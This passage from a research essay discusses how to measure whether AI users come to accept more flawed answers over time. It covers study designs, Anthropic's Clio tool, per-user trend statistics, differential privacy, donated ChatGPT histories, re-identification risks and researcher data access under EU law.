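None of these studies measured the worst answer that people would accept. Researchers could measure this by asking people to judge the same set of work before, during and after a loss of access. On GitHub, for example, they could adapt the test from the proposed 12-week trial and ask experienced reviewers whether they would merge a flawed pull request as it is or wait a few minutes for a corrected version.

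The researchers should supply the correction themselves. Otherwise, reviewers who have lost their assistant may accept a flaw only because it would now take them an hour to fix. Having reviewers judge the same set of work throughout also keeps changes in the task mix from affecting the result, since people postpone some tasks when they lose AI.

Nobody knows when the next ban or outage will come, so the panel has to be running already. It should consist mainly of regular users and include people in places or companies likely to keep access. Weekly tests would suit a ban, but for an outage the researchers would need a short test they could send within minutes. They should also ask whether participants used a VPN or another assistant.

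If 500 people in each of two countries take the tests, and the change in an individual's acceptance rate has a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error on the difference in average change between the countries would be about 2.5 points. This margin covers only chance differences between individuals, not the effects of anything else that may have happened in one of the countries.

Even a study of that size could miss drift, because a habit that took years to form may not disappear in a month. For example, years of AI use might raise the share of flawed work that people accept by 10 percentage points. If half of that increase wore off after six months without AI, only about 1 point would wear off in the first four weeks. A two-hour outage would have no visible effect.

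The Italian ban was a particularly poor time to look for such a reversal. ChatGPT was only four months old when the ban began, so even its earliest users had had little time to form habits.

The timing of any change would help explain it. If reviewers become more lenient as soon as they lose access and return to normal as soon as they get it back, they were probably short of time. If a habit is wearing off, they should become stricter gradually after losing access, and more lenient again only after using the assistant for a while.

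## Who holds the data, and what privacy protection lets them measure

To find drift in everyday use, researchers need records of the same people over many months and an audit of the answers those people received. No single organization has both.

| What researchers need | Who has it |
|---|---|
| One person's conversations, linked over time | The AI company, for as long as it keeps them, and the user, who can often export them |
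| The model that wrote each answer | The company, and sometimes the user's export |
| Ratings | The company and sometimes the user's export, but only for the few answers the user rated |
| Audited quality | Nobody, until someone grades the answers |
| Use of other assistants, search engines and colleagues | The user, and in part the employer |
| What became of the answer | The user or the employer |

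In the graduate student's case, the AI company has her chats but can't see whether she fixed the code afterwards. Her university may have the final script but not the chats. Only she knows how often she asked a different assistant or a colleague.

An employer that provides an assistant could have unusually good data, because it may be able to compare the chats with the finished work and with mistakes found later. But staff might behave differently, or refuse to take part, if their manager could find out how carefully they check the assistant's answers.

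### How Clio works

Clio, the tool Sharma and colleagues used to study Claude conversations, lets a company analyse millions of chats without anyone reading them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the process:

1. A language model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details. Ordinary software counts simpler features, such as the number of messages. Each feature is called a facet.
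2. Another model turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the summaries into k groups. It assigns each summary to the nearest of k centre points, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats.
3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. The minimum number of accounts stops one very active person from forming a group alone.
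4. A model reads a sample of summaries from each remaining group and writes a title and a description, again without private details.
5. A final model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.

Clio then arranges the groups, which can number in the thousands, under broader headings. If the student asked for help with a statistical test, an analyst might see only a group called "debug statistical code" and its size.

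When Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, it reconstructed the right categories with 94% accuracy. But in the *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), Anthropic warns that this figure applies only to topics, since the original tests did not cover judgements about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions. Anthropic also warns that if a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however small. A researcher who asked "What mistake did the user overlook?" would get a list of mistakes even from flawless answers, so the question needs an option for "none".

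### What separate transcripts hide

Privacy rules limited Sharma and colleagues to analyzing single transcripts. They call this consequential because some conclusions, such as whether people acted on Claude's advice, require context from several conversations.

Suppose a company samples conversations in January and again in June, and finds that users challenged 50% of errors both times. Perhaps nobody changed, or perhaps half the users went from 50% to 30% while the other half went from 50% to 70%. The company couldn't tell which from separate samples. Minimum group sizes can also hide change. If only a few people became much less demanding, their conversations might never form a group large enough to report.

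Short retention adds a second problem, because a company cannot compare recent conversations with older ones it has deleted. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues had to study trends in conversations that users had rated, which the company keeps longer.

The company could label conversations while it still has them and keep only the labels, which would give it a long record without storing private text for long. But nobody could correct the labels after the text was deleted. If auditors adopted a better definition of an error in June, they could not apply it to answers from January. So the company would still need a small sample of full conversations from users who had agreed to longer storage.

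Linking conversations is technically possible. Anthropic promises in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* that Clio's insights never concern a specific individual's behaviour. However, Tamkin and colleagues describe running Clio for safety investigations without the minimum group sizes and linking the results to individual accounts, with access limited to a small number of authorized staff. The obstacle to studying drift this way is therefore a policy, and there are good reasons for it, since users who accept that a company looks for spammers may not want it to record how gullible they are.

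People can also agree to be studied over time. Anthropic tells participants in its interview programme that if they take part more than once, it may analyse their answers together to see how their views change. It may also combine the answers with aggregated summaries of their Claude use. A panel study could start from this kind of consent, but it would also need linked conversations.

### A trend for each person

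OpenAI has shown that a company can follow individual users and publish only the overall pattern. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a joint project with the MIT Media Lab, studied heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. The researchers used automated classifiers to label emotional cues in each conversation, such as a user seeking comfort or the assistant calling the user "sweetie". They attached the labels to internal user identifiers, but did not read the conversations or store their contents for the study.

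For each user and each cue, they calculated the share of each day's conversations that contained the cue, then fitted a straight line through the daily shares. The slope shows whether the cue became more or less common for that person. They did this for users with at least 14 days of activity, about half of a group of roughly 6,000, and plotted the slopes from lowest to highest.

Most slopes were flat or falling, but a few users showed a clear rise that an average would have hidden. The slopes don't show the cause of the rise, which might have been the model or something in the person's life, such as a breakup.

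How users entered the study may also have biased the slopes. They joined after a day on which they ranked among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice mode. People are likely to have such a day when they are using ChatGPT unusually intensely, so some decline afterwards would be regression to the mean. A study of drift should choose users at random, preferably when they first sign up.

#### Applying the method to corrections

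A company could fit the same kind of line to the correction rate given an error. It would audit a random sample of each person's answers, label the errors and record whether the user challenged each one. It would also keep the date, the model version, and how serious and how visible each error was. For person i in month t, the line is

rᵢ(t) = aᵢ + bᵢt,

where r is the share of errors challenged, a is the starting level and b is the monthly change. A negative b means that the person is letting more errors through.

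One person's slope would be very imprecise. Suppose someone meets ten audited errors a month for six months and always has a 40% chance of challenging each one. Chance alone would give that person's slope a standard deviation of about 3.7 percentage points a month. About 9% of such people would appear to have a challenge rate falling by more than 5 points a month, although none of them had changed.

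The company therefore has to compare the spread of slopes with the spread that chance would produce. If the observed standard deviation were 5 points and chance alone would produce 3.7, real differences between people would have a standard deviation of about 3.4 points, because variances add and 3.7² + 3.4² is roughly 5². About 16% of users would then appear to be falling by more than 5 points a month, compared with the 9% expected from chance. The company could report that difference without knowing which individuals had really changed.

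If a fifth of answers contain an error, the audit would have to cover 50 answers per person each month to find ten errors. For 10,000 people over six months, that is 3 million answers, so an LLM judge would have to do nearly all of the grading.

### Adding noise to protect individuals

Removing names and small groups makes it harder to learn about one person from published results, but it doesn't guarantee privacy. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio by planting conversations among artificial medical chats and real ones from WildChat. Knowing only a target's age, gender and one symptom, they could extract the medical history from up to 65% of the target chats, and their confident answers were almost never wrong.

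Anthropic doubts that anyone could do this to the real system, because an attacker would not know when to plant the conversations and most of them would never enter the random sample. Anthropic also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks with the results it planned to publish, and they could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's details in advance, and that the audit did not consider this kind of attacker.

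Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. A method is differentially private if swapping one person's data for another's hardly changes the probability of any published result. More exactly, the swap can't make any result more than e^ε times as likely, so a smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy. The limit is about 1.1 times at ε = 0.1 and about 2.7 times at ε = 1.

Tamkin and colleagues write that such guarantees are hard to apply to Clio because it produces detailed written descriptions. A study of drift can avoid this difficulty by publishing only numbers. Suppose the company wants to report how many of 10,000 users saw their correction rate fall by more than 5 points a month, and the true count is 1,600. Swapping one person for another changes the count by at most 1, so the company can add random noise from a Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked curve, with a scale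 of 1/ε. It might publish 1,588 or 1,607 instead of 1,600.

With this distribution, the noise is within about 3/ε of zero 95% of the time, which means about 3 people at ε = 1 and 30 people at ε = 0.1. The table shows how much this noise can shift the published percentage, alongside the margin of error from studying only a sample of users.

| Users in the group | Margin from sampling | Margin from noise, ε = 1 | Margin from noise, ε = 0.1 |
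|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | ±0.7 points | ±0.03 points | ±0.3 points |
| 500 | ±3.2 points | ±0.6 points | ±6 points |
| 50 | ±10 points | ±6 points | ±60 points |

Strong privacy protection barely reduces the accuracy of a result for the whole group, but it makes the result useless for a group of 50, such as new users of one tool in one profession.

Publishing more results also makes each one less precise, because each reveals a little more about the same people and more noise is needed to protect them. In the simplest accounting, the ε values add up. If the company published the figure for 20 kinds of task every month for a year, it would have to add noise of about ±720 people to each of the 240 numbers to keep the total at ε = 1. Even if every figure covered all 10,000 users, the margin would be ±7.2 points, as large as the gap between 16% and the 9% expected from chance. More advanced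 accounting would reduce the noise but not remove the trade-off, so the company should decide in advance which few numbers it needs.

Differential privacy protects people from those who read the results. It doesn't stop the company from storing or misusing the underlying records, and it can't correct a biased audit.

### What outsiders can do with donated histories

Users can also hand over their own records. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, which for ChatGPT includes their conversations. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) paid 300 people to request and donate their chat histories. About half lived in the United States and the rest in Germany, Italy, Spain and France. They donated about 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026, containing about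 825,000 exchanges (a user's message and ChatGPT's reply).

These histories are much better suited to studying change than WildChat, in which nearly 95% of users have only one conversation. Karnam and colleagues found only 837 WildChat users who met their study's entry requirement of at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, and compared 300 of them with the donors. The donors had been active for an average of 714 days, compared with 333 for the WildChat users, and had 6.0 exchanges per conversation, compared with 2.6. WildChat users also knew from the start that others would see what they wrote, whereas most of the donated conversations took place before the donors had heard of the study.

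Over time, the donors brought a wider range of topics to ChatGPT, and after GPT-4o arrived in May 2024, health and mental health made up a larger share than they had with GPT-3.5. The proportion of donors who treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once in a month rose from around 40% to nearly 70% by mid-2025. The proportion who disclosed personal information rose from 60–70% to over 90%.

The result most relevant to standards is how often donors took up the questions and suggestions with which ChatGPT often ends a reply. They took up at least one in about 11% of conversations with more than one exchange before GPT-4o, and in almost 50% later. This rise doesn't by itself show that users became more compliant, because ChatGPT also began offering more suggestions, and longer conversations gave people more chances to accept one. To find out, researchers would need the share of suggestions users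 accepted over time, just as they need the share of errors users correct. Over the whole period, donors accepted about 43% of suggestions. Accepting one is also often sensible, and the count includes people who were answering a clarifying question.

GPT-4o did the labelling, and its labels for this measure matched human judgements 75% of the time in a test. Nobody checked the quality of ChatGPT's answers, so the study can't show whether donors came to accept worse ones.

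Outside researchers could add that audit. The donated files contain the answers and the model used for each, and some donors also provided their ratings. The donors averaged well over 100 exchanges a month, so researchers could often audit 50 answers per person per month. With 300 donors, ten errors per person per month, and individual slopes that vary as much as in the earlier example, the average trend would have a margin of error of about 0.6 points a month, or about 3 points between January and June. Researchers could then show donors some old answers they had received and ask whether they would still accept them.

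However, donors are not typical users. They agreed to share very private records for a few dollars, and the entry requirements excluded anyone who had tried ChatGPT briefly and left. Some donors may also have deleted embarrassing conversations before exporting the rest.

Through donation, researchers can combine one person's records from several services, which no AI company can match. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), Zaman and Garimella collected ChatGPT histories from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. In India, 212 participants also donated their Google searches and their YouTube search and viewing histories. With records like these, researchers could see whether a user who stopped correcting the assistant had started checking its answers in a search engine.

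#### Why removing names is not enough

In the same study, Zaman and Garimella found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages. They removed messages in which people explicitly described themselves, then asked an openly available language model to infer each person's country, gender and age group from the remaining messages.

They scored the guesses with F1, which combines the share of guesses that were right with the share of people in each group that the model found. A perfect score is 1. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. For country and gender, it reached most of its score with only the first 5% of a person's history.

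Knowing that someone is a young man in Brazil does not identify him, but it might when combined with his job, his illness and the town he asks about. The model also mistook half of the women for men, often because they discussed technical subjects, and did not correctly identify anyone as 45 or over. A researcher who used such guesses to compare drift between men and women would put many women who discuss technical subjects in the wrong group.

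Researchers should therefore treat donated histories as personal data even after removing the names. Karnam and colleagues store the donated histories on secure servers, do not share them, and plan to delete them within three years of finishing the project. This protects the donors, but other researchers can't check the labels or add their own audit without recruiting new donors.

### When a company studies its own product

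There is a good case for letting companies do this research. They can analyse stored conversations in place, include users who later left, and identify which model produced each answer. Outside studies that ask for consent lose many more people. Phang and colleagues recruited 2,539 participants for the 28-day trial that accompanied OpenAI's analysis, and 981 finished.

But a company has an interest in the answer. If users come to accept more mistakes, its satisfaction figures improve and it saves the cost of fixing them. Publishing that finding could embarrass the company and attract regulators. Its researchers also make many choices that affect the result, such as what counts as an error, which month to start from and which users to include. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition discourages companies from publishing usage data even when the public would benefit.

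Companies sometimes publish unwelcome results. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom were at Anthropic, reported that users liked potentially harmful conversations, and Phang and colleagues linked very heavy ChatGPT use to signs of emotional dependence. But outsiders can't tell what went unpublished. A company could make its findings more credible by registering its definitions and main outcome before looking at the data, as OpenAI and MIT did with the research questions for their trial. It could also promise to publish whatever it found and let outside experts grade the sample used to correct its LLM judge.

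#### Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers

In spring 2026, Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR design their own studies of Claude (Anthropic, *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026). Each group received results from about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and material that might help people misuse Claude, but had no other say in the findings. It also released the aggregate data publicly.

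The outside researchers still depended on Anthropic, which chose partners it already knew and trusted, ran the analysis itself and reviewed every group description before handing over the results. The researchers never saw the Claude conversations, so they tested their questions on WildChat. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude data. Anthropic removed one set of Oxford's results because it suspected that a badly worded question had distorted them.

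The pilot could not have detected drift in individual users, because each study drew a separate random sample from April and May 2026. Anthropic writes that it would have to reconsider the privacy risks if it supported research that followed users over time. The samples also left out business customers, whose employees may use Claude for much of their work.

#### Secure access and European law

A secure research environment would give outsiders more control. Approved researchers would work on servers run by the company or a trusted third party, using records with codes instead of names. They could write their own analysis, examine the labels and link one person's conversations, but could take away only results that had passed a privacy check. National statistics offices already offer this kind of access to sensitive records. To measure drift, researchers would need the environment to include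 the audit labels and the dates users left, as well as the chats.

In the EU, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to request non-public data from very large online platforms and search engines. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to public health or elections, or measures to reduce them. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. Detailed rules took effect in October 2025 and allow for access to the data through secure environments.

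The right under Article 40 covers only services that the European Commission has designated as very large, which requires an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. If a chatbot's search feature is designated, the right might not extend to the chatbot's other conversations. The list of designated services changes, so researchers have to check it before they apply.

Researchers would also have to argue that users' falling standards contribute to a systemic risk, which would be easier for medical advice than for statistical code. Even if they made that case, a company can ask the regulator to amend a request for data it does not have. Article 40 could give outsiders access to existing logs, but it would not make a company audit its answers or recover conversations it had already deleted.
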